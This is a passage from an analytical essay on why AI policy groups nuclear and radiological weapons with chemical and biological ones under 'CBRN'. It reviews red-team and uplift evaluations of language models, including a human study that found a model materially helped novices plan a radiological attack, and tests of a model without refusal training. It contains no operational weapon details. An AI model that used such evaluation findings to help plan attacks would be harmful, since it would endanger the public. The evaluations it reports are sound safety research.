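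The reporting rules were narrower still. Developers of the largest models had to tell the government what their red-teaming had found, but until the standards agency NIST issued guidance, the only weapons they had to report on were biological ones. The reporting threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations in training. It was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and no other weapon type had a special threshold.

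The section headed "CBRN Threats" follows the same pattern. It requires the homeland security report, a biosecurity study by the National Academies, and a long series of measures on synthetic DNA, including checks on what customers order from its manufacturers. The order has no comparable programme for sellers of industrial chemicals or owners of radioactive sources.

### OpenAI's reasons for its categories

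OpenAI published its first safety framework, the Preparedness Framework (Beta), on 18 December 2023. In it OpenAI (2023) set out four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. Each had four levels of risk, from low to critical. The framework is the only one of the 2023 documents that gives an explicit rationale for "grouping and naming" its categories, and it offers three considerations:

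1. Developers can often bring out a model's abilities in one field by extra training or special prompts for that field. Abilities in different fields also improve at different rates. A rise in any one category should therefore trigger the company's commitments, without waiting for the others.
2. Separate categories let the company use specialists to design tests and monitoring for each.
3. They also allow safeguards suited to one field, which reduces the need for broad restrictions that would disrupt everything else.

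These are good reasons for separating CBRN from persuasion or cybersecurity, but they are also reasons for dividing CBRN itself. A model's knowledge of virology can improve faster than its knowledge of nuclear physics, a virologist can't design a test of nuclear weapons knowledge, and a safeguard that blocks questions about pathogens does nothing about radioactive sources. Applied within CBRN, the three considerations would lead to at least two categories and perhaps four.

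OpenAI's case for grouping is more modest. It says that risks interact, and that it put some of them together for "operational efficiencies" and to keep the list fairly compact. Those are sensible reasons for a new team, but they are not a claim that the four kinds of weapon pose similar risks. OpenAI adds that it was looking for a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. Nuclear weapons could easily cause a catastrophe, but radiological weapons mostly could not, since they rarely kill many people.

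The descriptions of the risk levels focus on biological and chemical weapons. They use an introductory undergraduate biology course as an example of basic training, a disease agent comparable to those on the US government's most serious list as an example of a highly dangerous new threat, and a vaccine as an example of a missing defence. The framework also says that giving novices the ability to create CBRN threats would call for a drastic response, especially in biology and chemistry, where the material requirements are "not as onerous". So the first version of the framework already contained the main argument for treating the four types differently. OpenAI later narrowed the category, which its *GPT-5* system card calls "Biological and Chemical".

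### The 2024 homeland security report

The Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote the report that Biden's order had requested. The report was 24 pages long, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The office consulted the Department of Energy, AI companies, academics and outside testers, finished the report in late April 2024 and released it on 21 June.

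The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) report is mostly about chemical and biological weapons. Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) summarises the main concern, which is that public AI tools could make it easier to find out how to compose, develop and deliver such weapons. According to the report, wider use of AI would also make gaps in existing US rules on chemical and biological security matter more. It mostly discusses the two types of weapon together. It recommends keeping sensitive chemical and biological data out of model training, and tightening access to specialised software for designing biological molecules or planning chemical synthesis.

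In biology, the office worried that an attacker might use "cloud labs", laboratories that customers operate remotely, to work without their own bench and equipment, perhaps anonymously. It also saw benefits in disease surveillance and diagnosis.

The report contained much less on radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Nextgov, its only specific reference to the nuclear field concerns possible benefits of AI. Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the office, said in an interview for FedScoop's *DHS official* that chemical and biological information was widely available online, where AI developers could collect it, whereas radiological and nuclear research was often on closed networks and might be classified. She added that the Department of Energy was preparing a separate, classified report, and that her office had "ceded" the radiological and nuclear question to it.

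Her first reason fits nuclear weapons better than radiological ones. GPT-4's testers had already obtained general information about dirty bombs from a model trained on public text. The other report may not have covered radiological weapons, since an Energy Department spokesperson described it to FedScoop as a report on nuclear threats and AI. Both departments may have given radiological weapons little attention.

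In *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, Nover suggested to Callahan that the four threats were very different and asked whether her choice of chemical and biological weapons was about timing more than severity. She answered that every WMD threat was improbable but serious, and that AI was more mature in chemistry and biology. In both interviews she said that the remit covered all four threats because the executive order had asked for CBRN.

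### Three explanations for the borrowing

*Officials reused existing language.* The wording of the executive order supports this, because it tends to vary with the agency assigned the work. The order's instructions to Homeland Security, which had a CBRN office, refer to CBRN threats. The list for the Department of Energy, which includes "nonproliferation" and "energy-security" threats, looks like a summary of that department's responsibilities. Callahan told FedScoop that her office's subject was "usually summarized as" CBRN, and she seems to have seen no need to justify the term.

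But the language was more administrative than legal. The order's definitions cite statutes for "artificial intelligence" and "critical infrastructure", and explain even specialised terms such as "omics". They spell out the letters of CBRN but don't define a CBRN weapon or refer to any of Congress's existing definitions of weapons of mass destruction. The July commitments also count against this explanation, because they use only part of the standard phrase, and an official copying it would probably have kept all of it. The habits of federal officials also can't explain why OpenAI tested the four types before the White House published either document.

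*Developers brought in people from national security.* There is good evidence that such people took part in the work on GPT-4. Gaulkin names some of them, and the NATO footnote is the sort of thing an arms control specialist would add. It is less clear that they chose the category. OpenAI says it selected fields and looked for experts in them, so it may have recruited the nuclear specialists because nuclear risk was already on its list. Shoker, who worked at OpenAI, is a plausible source of the wording, but that is a guess based on her role. Mądry, whose team built the later framework, is a computer scientist from MIT.

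DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) relays a Politico report about RAND's part in the drafting and mentions the order's reporting requirements. Those requirements name only biological weapons, so if RAND shaped them, its influence favoured biology over the four-part label, even though RAND had provided research support to the Gilmore Commission, which wrote about "CBRN terrorism" in 1999. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports a statement by Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI at the time, that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". Neither article covers who chose the term CBRN.

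*The label was familiar to governments.* OpenAI began using the acronym in a paper for a government summit, where it called CBRN capabilities a "national security-related" domain, and Mądry then used it in the Senate. The timing suggests that OpenAI may have chosen the label because officials knew it, but no document gives this as a motive. OpenAI also didn't use the label throughout the summit paper, as it probably would have if it had chosen the term to suit officials.

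The effects of using a familiar category are easier to document than the motive for using it. The homeland security report proposed adding AI to existing presidential memoranda on biodefence, food security and WMD terrorism, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. It also suggested CBRN training for people who test AI models, provided they passed background checks or held security clearances. An agency can make such proposals quickly when a new risk has the same name as an old one. Callahan recalled the July promises as covering "high-risk threats, like CBRN", although the drafters had left out nuclear weapons.

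On this evidence, specialists in arms control probably influenced how OpenAI described its first tests, and officials' habits probably explain the wording of the executive order. Nobody has published the drafts, so both judgements rest on who was present and how the texts read. Familiarity better explains how the label spread afterwards. In its 2024 review of AI regulation, the research group Convergence Analysis quotes a passage of the EU's AI Act which says that "international approaches" have identified chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The passage also mentions lowered barriers to entry for weapons "development, design acquisition, or use". This wording is close to the White House's sentence of July 2023, which left out nuclear weapons.

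## Whether nuclear and radiological weapons belong in the category

The officials and developers who brought CBRN into AI policy said very little about why nuclear and radiological weapons should be part of it. Four arguments support keeping them. A nuclear attack would do so much harm that even a small added risk matters. Nobody without access to classified knowledge can rule out that a model would help. Governments already manage the four threats together. And a developer that takes a threat off its list may stop looking for it. These arguments don't depend on one another, and they don't all support the same policy. Severity, for example, is a much weaker reason to worry about dirty bombs than about nuclear weapons.

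### Severity and small probabilities

The argument from severity has three premises. Few other attacks could do as much harm as a nuclear explosion in a city. The expected harm from a threat is its probability multiplied by its consequences, so even a small rise in the probability of an enormous harm matters a great deal. And a frontier model might cause such a rise by helping someone who would otherwise have failed. If all three hold, developers should test whether their models can help someone make a nuclear weapon, even if they think it unlikely.

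Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, put numbers on the first two premises in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006). He assumed that a terrorist nuclear attack would cost the world $4 trillion. On that figure, even a 1 per cent chance of an attack within ten years amounts to an expected loss of $40 billion. An AI model that raised the chance by a tenth of a percentage point would add $4 billion to the expected loss, which could justify spending a lot on testing.

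Bunn's main numerical example was much more pessimistic, giving a 29 per cent chance of an attack within ten years. He noted that informed estimates at the time ranged from 1 to 50 per cent. No attack happened in the two decades after he wrote, but this is weak evidence against his figure, because at 29 per cent a decade there is still about an even chance of no attack in twenty years.

The third premise is the doubtful one. The size of the harm doesn't show how much a model would contribute to it, and most nuclear security specialists who have looked at the question think a terrorist's main problem is one a model would do little to solve.

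### Material is scarcer than information

The main obstacle for a would-be nuclear terrorist is getting fissile material rather than information. Lackner and Kara (2025) explain why in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, written for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research and training organisation. They think a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond any non-state group, but that a group might be able to build a crude device using information that is already public. The material is much harder to get because states mostly keep it behind armed guards, barriers and computer security.

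On this view, a model adds little because enough information was already public before the model existed. That is reassuring about AI, but the availability of the information is itself worrying.

Lackner and Kara cite an older article, Wier and Bunn's *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction* (2006), for the claim about crude devices. Wier and Bunn examined the physics, the materials and the principles of weapon design to judge how hard the task would be, and concluded that few operations would be harder for terrorists to carry out. But they saw "few grounds for confidence" that a highly capable group would fail if it had a stolen bomb or enough material to make one.

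In principle a group could produce the nuclear material as well as the bomb. CSBA, a defence think tank in Washington, considers this the most difficult and least likely route for terrorists. Bunn leaves it out of his model and assumes that a group would get the material through theft by outsiders or insiders, on the black market, or from a willing state. Knowledge of nuclear physics isn't the main requirement for any of these.

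Some specialists think that even this overstates the danger. The 2006 review essay *Nuclear Terrorism* calls the threat of a device that terrorists build from scratch "greatly exaggerated", but stresses that it is not insignificant. If Wier and Bunn are right, a capable group with nuclear material would have a fair chance of building a device without a chatbot, so an AI model has less to add. If the sceptics are right because know-how is scarce, nuclear terrorism is less likely today, but a model that supplied the know-how would make more difference.

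When OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities out of its tracked categories in 2025, it relied on the difficulty of getting fissile material and the amount of expertise, much of it classified, that a working weapon requires (*Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The lack of material would still hold a group back however good the models became, but the need for expertise is reassuring only as long as the models lack it too.

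### An example with invented probabilities

Suppose a group has decided to build a crude nuclear device. It must obtain the material, learn how to make a device, make it, and get it to a target without being caught. If these four steps are independent, the chance of success is their probabilities multiplied together. All the numbers in this table are invented, only to show how the multiplication works.

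| Invented case | Material | Knowledge | Making | Delivery | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 1% | 80% | 25% | 50% | 1 in 1,000 |
| AI makes knowledge perfect | 1% | 100% | 25% | 50% | 1 in 800 |
| AI doubles the chance of getting material | 2% | 80% | 25% | 50% | 1 in 500 |
| AI helps with every step | 1.5% | 100% | 40% | 60% | About 1 in 280 |
| Knowledge is scarce, no AI help | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 1 in 8,000 |
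| Knowledge is scarce, AI makes it perfect | 1% | 100% | 25% | 50% | 1 in 800 |

If the group already has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at the knowledge step, raising that to 100 per cent improves its overall chances by only a quarter, and a better model could add nothing more through that step. Doubling the small chance of getting material adds four times as much risk as perfecting knowledge does. If AI helps moderately with every step, the overall chance is 3.6 times what it was, although no step other than knowledge has become easy.

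The last two rows show what happens if the sceptics are right about know-how. In that case, the starting risk is eight times lower, but AI raises it tenfold. Someone who thinks nuclear terrorism is very unlikely because terrorists lack the know-how therefore has more reason to test models for that knowledge, at least in terms of proportional change.

Bunn's own calculation has the same structure with fewer steps. He put the chance of acquiring the material at 20 per cent, of turning it into a working bomb at 40 per cent and of delivering and detonating it at 70 per cent, which gives 5.6 per cent for each attempt. If AI raised the 40 per cent to 50, the chance of an attack within ten years would rise from 29 to about 35 per cent. That is a very large increase in risk from the same one-quarter improvement that looked small in the table. The effect of a given amount of help depends heavily on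 how likely the attack was without it.

The table treats the steps as independent, but a group with the money and discipline to obtain material is probably better at the other steps too. The table also starts after the group has decided to try, whereas Bunn also counted attempts and expected groups to try more often when they thought their chances were good. A model could therefore increase the risk just by making the project look feasible, even if its technical advice was poor.

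The material bottleneck weakens the argument from severity but doesn't refute it. With Bunn's figure of $4 trillion in harm, raising the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 800 still adds $1 billion of expected harm per attempt, which is enough to justify some testing of the nuclear information that models can provide. But the table also suggests that extra protection would usually do the most good at the material step, and AI developers don't control access to nuclear material.

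### States can make their own material

The fissile-material objection is much weaker for states than for groups that have to steal or buy what they need. A state can mine uranium and build the plants to process it, so technical help may directly ease the hardest step, which is getting the material.

Stewart (2024), in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs*, a note from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives an idea of where such help might come in. Ian Stewart describes nuclear weapons production as a long series of industrial processes, from mining to the manufacture of the weapon itself. Each needs its own scientific and engineering knowledge, and many benefit from computer modelling. He then lists five ways in which a language model might contribute:

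- brainstorming a production process;
- giving technical help when something goes wrong;
- writing code to test a design or simulate a process;
- designing parts;
- sending the designs to a manufacturer.

Stewart thought brainstorming would add little, because the information is probably already in books and on the web. He named code for design and simulation as one of the key areas where models could help. A novice would get little from such code, but an engineer in a government programme could compare its results with those of a real plant and might save months.

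In early 2024, he wrote that models seemed unable to produce functional engineering designs, and pointed to the gibberish lettering in an AI-generated picture on his own cover. Models have since become much better at writing code and operating technical software, which makes his concern about simulation more pressing.

But states also have less need of a commercial chatbot. A government that is serious about nuclear weapons has its own scientists. It can also run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters have been published, on its own computers, where no AI company can see what it asks. Refusals and monitoring at OpenAI or Anthropic would not stop such a government, though they might deny it the most capable models.

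A study of whether a novice can produce a better plan with a model's help doesn't measure whether a state's team of forty engineers would finish a nuclear weapon a year sooner with that help. If nuclear weapons stay in the category because of the risk from states, evaluations need experienced engineers as test subjects and a threshold that includes time saved.

Stewart also gives a legal reason for caution that applies regardless of the size of the uplift. Governments apply export controls to technical assistance with CBRN weapons and dual-use technologies. A company whose model helped a foreign user solve a manufacturing problem might therefore break the law, even if the user could have found the answer in a library.

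### From weapon design to the security of facilities

In 2025 the Vienna Center and the Frontier Model Forum organised a series of workshops where AI developers and nuclear security experts discussed these risks. The Forum, an industry body that the leading AI developers set up to work on safety, paid for the workshops. Lackner and Kara describe two online meetings, in July and October, and consultations with individual experts and groups. This work led to their paper and to the Forum's update in January 2026.

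Both documents leave weapon design aside. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) explains that it's hard to make progress on design without extensive nuclear expertise and highly classified information. The organisers could avoid this problem by looking at an earlier stage, the protection of the places that hold the material. Lackner and Kara add that if material is the bottleneck, its security is the most urgent concern anyway, and people can discuss it without going into how a device works.

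The experts said the most severe outcomes were theft of nuclear material that might be usable in a device and sabotage that released a large amount of radiation from a nuclear facility.

Lackner and Kara divide an attack on a facility into choosing a target, planning and execution. The participants generally expected models to help most with choosing and planning, because a model can draw conclusions from public records that are too long and technical for most people to work through. An attacker would probably still need physical access at the highest-risk sites. Some experts weren't sure how much of this was new, because computers could sift large amounts of data before the latest models appeared. In its summary, the Forum says AI may accelerate existing threats more than it creates new ones.

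Very little of this help is specifically nuclear. The Forum lists three abilities that worried the experts: combining scattered information to find weaknesses, planning complex attacks, and deceiving staff or manipulating systems. It notes that all three also matter for other critical infrastructure, which includes dams and electricity grids. In biology and chemistry, testers can often identify specific knowledge that is dangerous in itself. The Forum says this is difficult in nuclear security, where the danger is hard to separate from the general problem of getting past a site's defences.

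If that is right, testing a model's knowledge of nuclear physics would miss most of the risk. Testing whether it can plan an intrusion into a well-defended industrial site might detect the risk without any nuclear content, and developers already run tests of this general kind for cyberattacks. The Forum also suggests that it may be better to focus on testing and strengthening the facilities than on the abilities of AI models.

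Sabotage doesn't clearly belong in the older category either. In the 1980s, negotiators of a radiological weapons treaty disagreed about whether it should cover attacks on nuclear installations. The workshop experts considered such an attack one of the two worst things that could happen.

The workshops are good evidence of how specialists in nuclear security see the problem, but not of how much a model might help with weapon design, because the organisers excluded that subject at the start. Lackner and Kara present their work as independent, and they conclude that responsibility for the risk will fall "disproportionately" on the nuclear security community. The funding is relevant because this conclusion suits the AI companies behind the Forum. Their reasons for it are sound, though. Nuclear sites differ a great deal and their defences are secret, so no developer could anticipate every route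 to an attack, and anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model.

### What outsiders can't rule out

The argument from secrecy is that much of the relevant knowledge is classified and most people at AI companies don't have it, so they can't tell whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon or is simply wrong. They therefore can't say that the model is safe, and it seems prudent to keep the category until somebody can.

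But being unable to rule something out is not evidence for it. Secrecy also gives some protection, as Mary Ellen Callahan of the Department of Homeland Security argued in 2024, because models learn mainly from public text. That protection is incomplete. Lackner and Kara warn that a model might infer sensitive facts by combining public ones, and if they are right about crude devices, a group might not need any secrets.

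A more practical objection is that a company can't enforce a threshold it has no way to measure. The Forum says that without realistic information about threats and vulnerabilities, developers will struggle to design good tests or decide what level of ability counts as a risk. OpenAI cited the field's secrecy as one reason for removing nuclear weapons from its tracked categories. People have drawn opposite conclusions from the same premise, but it most directly supports testing by people with security clearances, which in the United States means working with the national laboratories.

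Secrecy also makes the public evidence hard to interpret. According to *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the page for the Frontier Model Forum's ongoing programme, the Forum will release material only after careful expert review, because publications could spread dangerous information or draw unwelcome attention to it. A lack of published examples of serious nuclear assistance therefore doesn't show that nobody has seen one.

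### The habits of governments

The administrative argument is that governments already manage the four threats together through shared laws, offices and training. A company that uses the same category knows whom to call, can hire people with the right background, and can expect officials to understand its reports.

This argument was stronger before Congress broke up the combined homeland security office, separating nuclear detection from disease surveillance. The 2026 budget request, published by GovInfo, shows funding for the National Biosurveillance Integration Center, which monitors outbreaks, moving to an account that also covers the department's privacy office.

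Even before the break-up, the office's 2024 report on AI had left the nuclear question to the Department of Energy. CDO Magazine still titled its article on the report *DHS Report Highlights AI’s Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024), although the report barely assessed nuclear risk.

A shared vocabulary still helps companies and governments communicate. But it isn't a reason to think that one team can assess all four types of weapon, or that a model dangerous in one field is dangerous in the others.

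### The blind spot

Developers mostly test for the threats on their lists. If a developer takes nuclear and radiological weapons off its list, it may be nobody's job to notice that a new model is good at helping with them. This is a reason to keep them on the list even if the risk is small now, since it might grow.

A company may list a type of weapon without testing for it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations, names all four weapon types under CBRN, but its two upper risk tiers describe biological and chemical threats. Outsiders may miss such a gap if they assume that the company examines everything the label covers. A company can also look for dangers that aren't on its list. OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* included a separate process for identifying "unknown unknowns".

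The best evidence for the blind-spot argument comes from Amazon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested an unreleased model across all four fields and confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. A developer that tested only biology and chemistry would have missed it. It also seems very unlikely that a general search for unknown dangers would have led anyone to run a large human study of dirty bombs.

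This argument is stronger than the other three. But it supports testing AI models on each kind of weapon from time to time, which a company could do as easily with four separate categories as with one.

### Radiological weapons are a different problem

Much of the reasoning about nuclear weapons doesn't apply to radiological ones, first because radiological weapons are much less destructive. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in *Dirty Bombs* that a nuclear explosion is millions of times more powerful than a dirty bomb. Contamination and panic are serious harms, but Bunn's $4 trillion figure doesn't justify valuing a tiny added probability of a dirty bomb at billions of dollars.

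The objection about fissile material also needs changing for radiological weapons, because they don't require any. They can be made with the radioactive sources used in hospitals and industry, which are held in far more places than plutonium is. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Dirty Bombs* describes acquiring the material as harder than building the device, so material is still the main obstacle, though a lower one than for nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Dirty Bombs* calls radiological weapons far less harmful than nuclear ones and much simpler to build.

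If the chance of getting material in the invented table were 20 per cent instead of 1 per cent and nothing else changed, the overall chance of success would be 20 times higher. A given improvement in any other step would also add 20 times as much risk. A model's help would therefore produce more extra attacks, though each would do far less damage.

Amazon's result is surprising, because a dirty bomb takes little expertise beyond what a conventional bomb requires, and one would therefore expect a model to be of little help. The likeliest explanation is that planning an attack involves much more than assembling a device, and that beginners need help with the rest.

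A specialist in radiation protection can probably judge most answers about radiological weapons without access to nuclear weapon secrets, so developers have less excuse for leaving this part of the testing to governments. Radiological weapons tend to get less attention than nuclear ones when the two are grouped together. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would prioritize nuclear research because nuclear risks were probably much more severe. Lackner and Kara acknowledge in a note that their concern about theft and sabotage applies equally to facilities with highly radioactive sources, but they left those facilities out to keep the project manageable, so the workshops concentrated on the material that is hardest to steal.

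Classifying weapons by how a model could help an attacker and how many people might die would probably put radiological weapons closer to small chemical attacks than to nuclear weapons. Radiological and nuclear weapons are paired because both involve radiation, which matters much more for decontamination than for testing a chatbot.

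## What tests of nuclear and radiological assistance have measured

Most of the public evidence on whether AI models help people plan radiological or nuclear attacks comes from the Amazon study of July 2026. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies of weapons uplift with human participants, nine of which dealt only or mainly with biology. The tenth, which Anthropic ran in 2024 with 30 experts, combined all four CBRN fields and found no significant uplift. Developers have also described their own tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models, but they usually omit the numbers needed to judge the tests.

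### Amazon's study of 527 non-experts

Earlier researchers had defined novices, tasks and success in different ways, which made their results hard to compare. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon or the consultancy Nemesys Insights, responded with a set of rules they call Threshold Exceedance Criteria. The rules set in advance who may take part, which stages of an attack a plan must cover and how large an improvement counts as "material".

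The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, largely through universities and social media, and got 527 usable participants. Those in the radiological part had taken at least one college-level course that covered radiation but had not finished a degree in physics or a related field. The nuclear part required no coursework, and nobody in it had taken more than two courses in nuclear science. The study excluded specialists because they could plan an attack without a model, so its results don't apply to state weapons programmes.

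In each field, one group spent a day writing an attack plan with only an ordinary search engine and other public tools. A second group had the model from the start. A third wrote a plan without the model on the first day and came back on a second day to revise it with the model's help. This gave the researchers two measures:

- *Generative uplift* is help in creating a plan from scratch. It compares the second group's plans with all the plans that people wrote on the first day without the model.
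- *Revisionist uplift* is help in improving an existing plan. It compares each revised plan in the third group with the same person's first version.

Some of the improvement on the revisionist measure could have come from four more hours of work, because nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model. The generative measure doesn't have this problem, since everyone in that comparison had a single six-hour session.

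Four to six experts rated each plan without being told whether its writer had used the model. Technical experts scored accuracy and completeness on eleven-point scales and estimated the chance that each step would work. Specialists in terrorism, policing or military operations estimated the chance that the attacker would get through each stage without being stopped. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, after a correction for the number of comparisons, and had to be at least one point out of ten or ten percentage points. At least one rating had to meet both conditions on both measures of uplift.

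Only the radiological plans passed.

| Field | Goal in the scenario | Material uplift | Model-assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Estimated chance of delivery | Threshold from past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | At least 100 casualties | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | At least 100 serious infections | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | At least 100 people exposed to dangerous radiation | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
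| Nuclear | Obtain material for one weapon and smuggle it abroad | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

The chemical and radiological rows show why a test of answer quality can't replace a test of uplift. Experts judged the model's instruction to match their own level about equally often in both fields, but it made a material difference only in radiological planning. Chemical planners with a search engine apparently did nearly as well as those with the model.

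The last two columns show a separate test of reliability, which compared the experts' estimates with the outcomes of known plots. Three of the 42 radiological plots in the database led to the use of radioactive material, so the researchers set the radiological threshold at 7 per cent. Chemical plotters had succeeded far more often, so the chemical threshold was 55 per cent. The radiological plans, at 23 per cent, passed partly because their threshold was so low. They would have failed the chemical test, while the chemical plans, at 11 per cent, would have passed the radiological one. The finding of material uplift doesn't depend on these thresholds, so it is the stronger of the two results.

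The result is still modest. In their table of earlier work, Gupta and colleagues describe the radiological effect as "slightly above" the threshold. The generative comparison used 35 plans written with the model and 85 written without it, the smallest sample of the four fields. The clearest improvement was in the technical quality of plans that people had written with the model from the start. Technical experts gave those plans an average 28 per cent chance of delivery, against 17 per cent for plans that people had revised with the model. Operational experts rated the revised plans higher, at 28 per cent against 21 per cent. The model may have helped with different things in the two situations, though the groups were also made up of different people.

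The harm threshold matters as much as the statistics. The imagined radiological attacker was a lone man with $7,500 who wanted to expose at least 100 people to dangerous radiation at a public event. Exposing that many people would be a serious crime, but most of them might survive. The worst of the 42 real plots had caused 50 casualties.

In the nuclear scenario, participants played a black-market smuggler with $75,000, and their plans ended once the material had crossed a border. Nobody planned a weapon, and the experts did not estimate casualties. The result is therefore evidence about theft and smuggling, which most specialists consider the hardest stage, but not about whether the model could help design a nuclear weapon.

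The ratings are experts' opinions of written plans that nobody carried out. Before the model's wider release, Amazon trained it on examples aimed at the weaknesses the study had found and updated the system that moderates its conversations. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they repeated the test, but give no figures for the repeat.

### The usual ranking of the four threats

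People who work on AI risk generally rank biological weapons first and radiological weapons near the bottom. For example, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls biological weapons "by far the biggest of the four threats" and is willing to accept OpenAI's decision to stop tracking nuclear and radiological ones.

Amazon's result doesn't overturn that ranking, which is mainly about how many people could die. The biological scenario used a disease that isn't known to spread from person to person, so the scores didn't account for a possible pandemic. But on this test, the radiological planners gained the most from the model and the biological planners the least.

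The order could easily change with another task or another model. Gupta and colleagues list a 2026 biology study in which novices with access to models were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks, and a laboratory trial with 153 novices that found no significant effect on its main outcome. Biology has enough studies for researchers to notice such disagreements. The radiological finding should be independently repeated at least once, preferably with a group that revises its plans without a model.

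### OpenAI's panel of nine specialists

In 2024, before it stopped tracking nuclear and radiological risks, OpenAI tested whether its models could help with such weapons. The *o1 System Card* describes three tests of o1, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem before it answers.

For the first test, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team recruited nine specialists in radiological and nuclear topics from industry and government. They worked with a version of o1 that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. After instruction in OpenAI's four risk levels and a 20-question quiz, they held 42 conversations with the model and rated each one. Four conversations were initially rated High, but other experts reviewed those and lowered the ratings, which left 32 Low and 10 Medium. The released version of o1 refused every prompt that had led to a Medium or High rating,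 and OpenAI rated it "Low" for radiological and nuclear weapons.

That rating describes the model with its safeguards working. The ten Medium conversations are better evidence of the model's knowledge. A High rating brought in extra reviewers but a Low rating did not, so the review procedure could correct only ratings that were too high. The panel had no comparison group, so its ratings don't measure uplift.

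Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT, wrote the other two tests for OpenAI, both sets of multiple-choice questions. The first had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, chosen for their relevance to nonproliferation, and the released o1 beat the earlier GPT-4o on it by 20 per cent. The second had 87 harder questions that called for expert or tacit knowledge, the sort people normally pick up on the job, and o1 answered 70 per cent of them correctly.

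The score of 70 per cent is hard to interpret because OpenAI reports no human score for either set, although it does for several of the biology tests in the same document. On one of those, a set of questions about laboratory procedures, 19 scientists with PhDs had a median score of 42 per cent. The 87 questions also combine radiological and nuclear topics in a single score, so a model could do well on one topic and badly on the other without the total showing it.

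The biggest limitation, which OpenAI disclosed, was that it had used no classified information and so could not assess some of the steps in making a weapon. It wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would need the US Department of Energy. With that caveat, it believed the released model "cannot meaningfully assist" in developing a nuclear or radiological weapon. The US and British government institutes that tested o1 at about the same time looked at biology, cyberattacks and software development, and NIST credits other US agencies with help on the first two.

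### What later system cards disclose

In January 2025, OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* gave the model a single "Medium" rating for CBRN as a whole. Three months later, OpenAI made nuclear and radiological abilities a research category and promised, in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, to develop threat models and "advanced capability evaluations" for its research categories. The headline ratings for its newer models do not cover nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) opens by rating the models "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and below "High" for AI self-improvement. Notebookcheck reports that GPT-6 Astra, whose card followed in September, is rated "High" for biological and chemical risk.

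Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) discloses more, giving separate red-teaming findings for each of the four fields. Experts worked through attack scenarios stage by stage and judged the model's answers against a short summary of what the internet alone would provide. For biological, chemical and radiological attacks, they thought the model might save an attacker some time, but its answers lacked detail and correct multi-step instructions. The nuclear answers were "generally accurate and actionable" but added little to what was already on the web.

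Surprisingly, nuclear weapons were the field with the most usable answers. Google DeepMind found little cause for concern because the information was already public. That is reasonable if an attacker would have found and understood the same pages without the model, but less reassuring if beginners struggle mainly to identify the accurate pages and combine them. Only a study with a control group could show which is true.

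Google also hired outside testers for radiological and nuclear risks. They gave Gemini 3 Pro the second-lowest of four grades, "moderate malign misuse potential", and judged its answers too incomplete to provide significant uplift. Google's report doesn't name the testers or say how many scenarios they used. It publishes multiple-choice scores only for biology and chemistry, and the laboratory trial it cites was in biology. Google DeepMind tested an earlier version of the model that it considered similar to the released one, and the report is now a year old.

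Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) has a section on "CBRN evaluations". According to a bibliographic summary, its threat models focus on biological risks, and its tests include virology tasks, bioweapons questions and DNA screening. The later Opus 4.5 card also draws a single conclusion for CBRN. By 2026, at least one assessment had a more exact label. Anthropic confined it to chemical and biological weapons, or "CB", and it is the subject of MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*.

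According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the company relies on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, to assess its models for nuclear proliferation risks. The NNSA's results are not public, so outsiders can learn that testing takes place but not how well any version of Claude did.

xAI is the plainest about doing nothing. "We do not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities," it writes in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), just after reporting strong abilities in biology and chemistry. It then points to strong existing nonproliferation regimes as a reason to consider the risk of malicious use low. This is an argument about guards and treaties, and it tells the reader nothing about what Grok 4 knows. It also fits nuclear weapons much better than radiological ones. Still, a reader of the card at least knows that there is no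 test behind the judgement.

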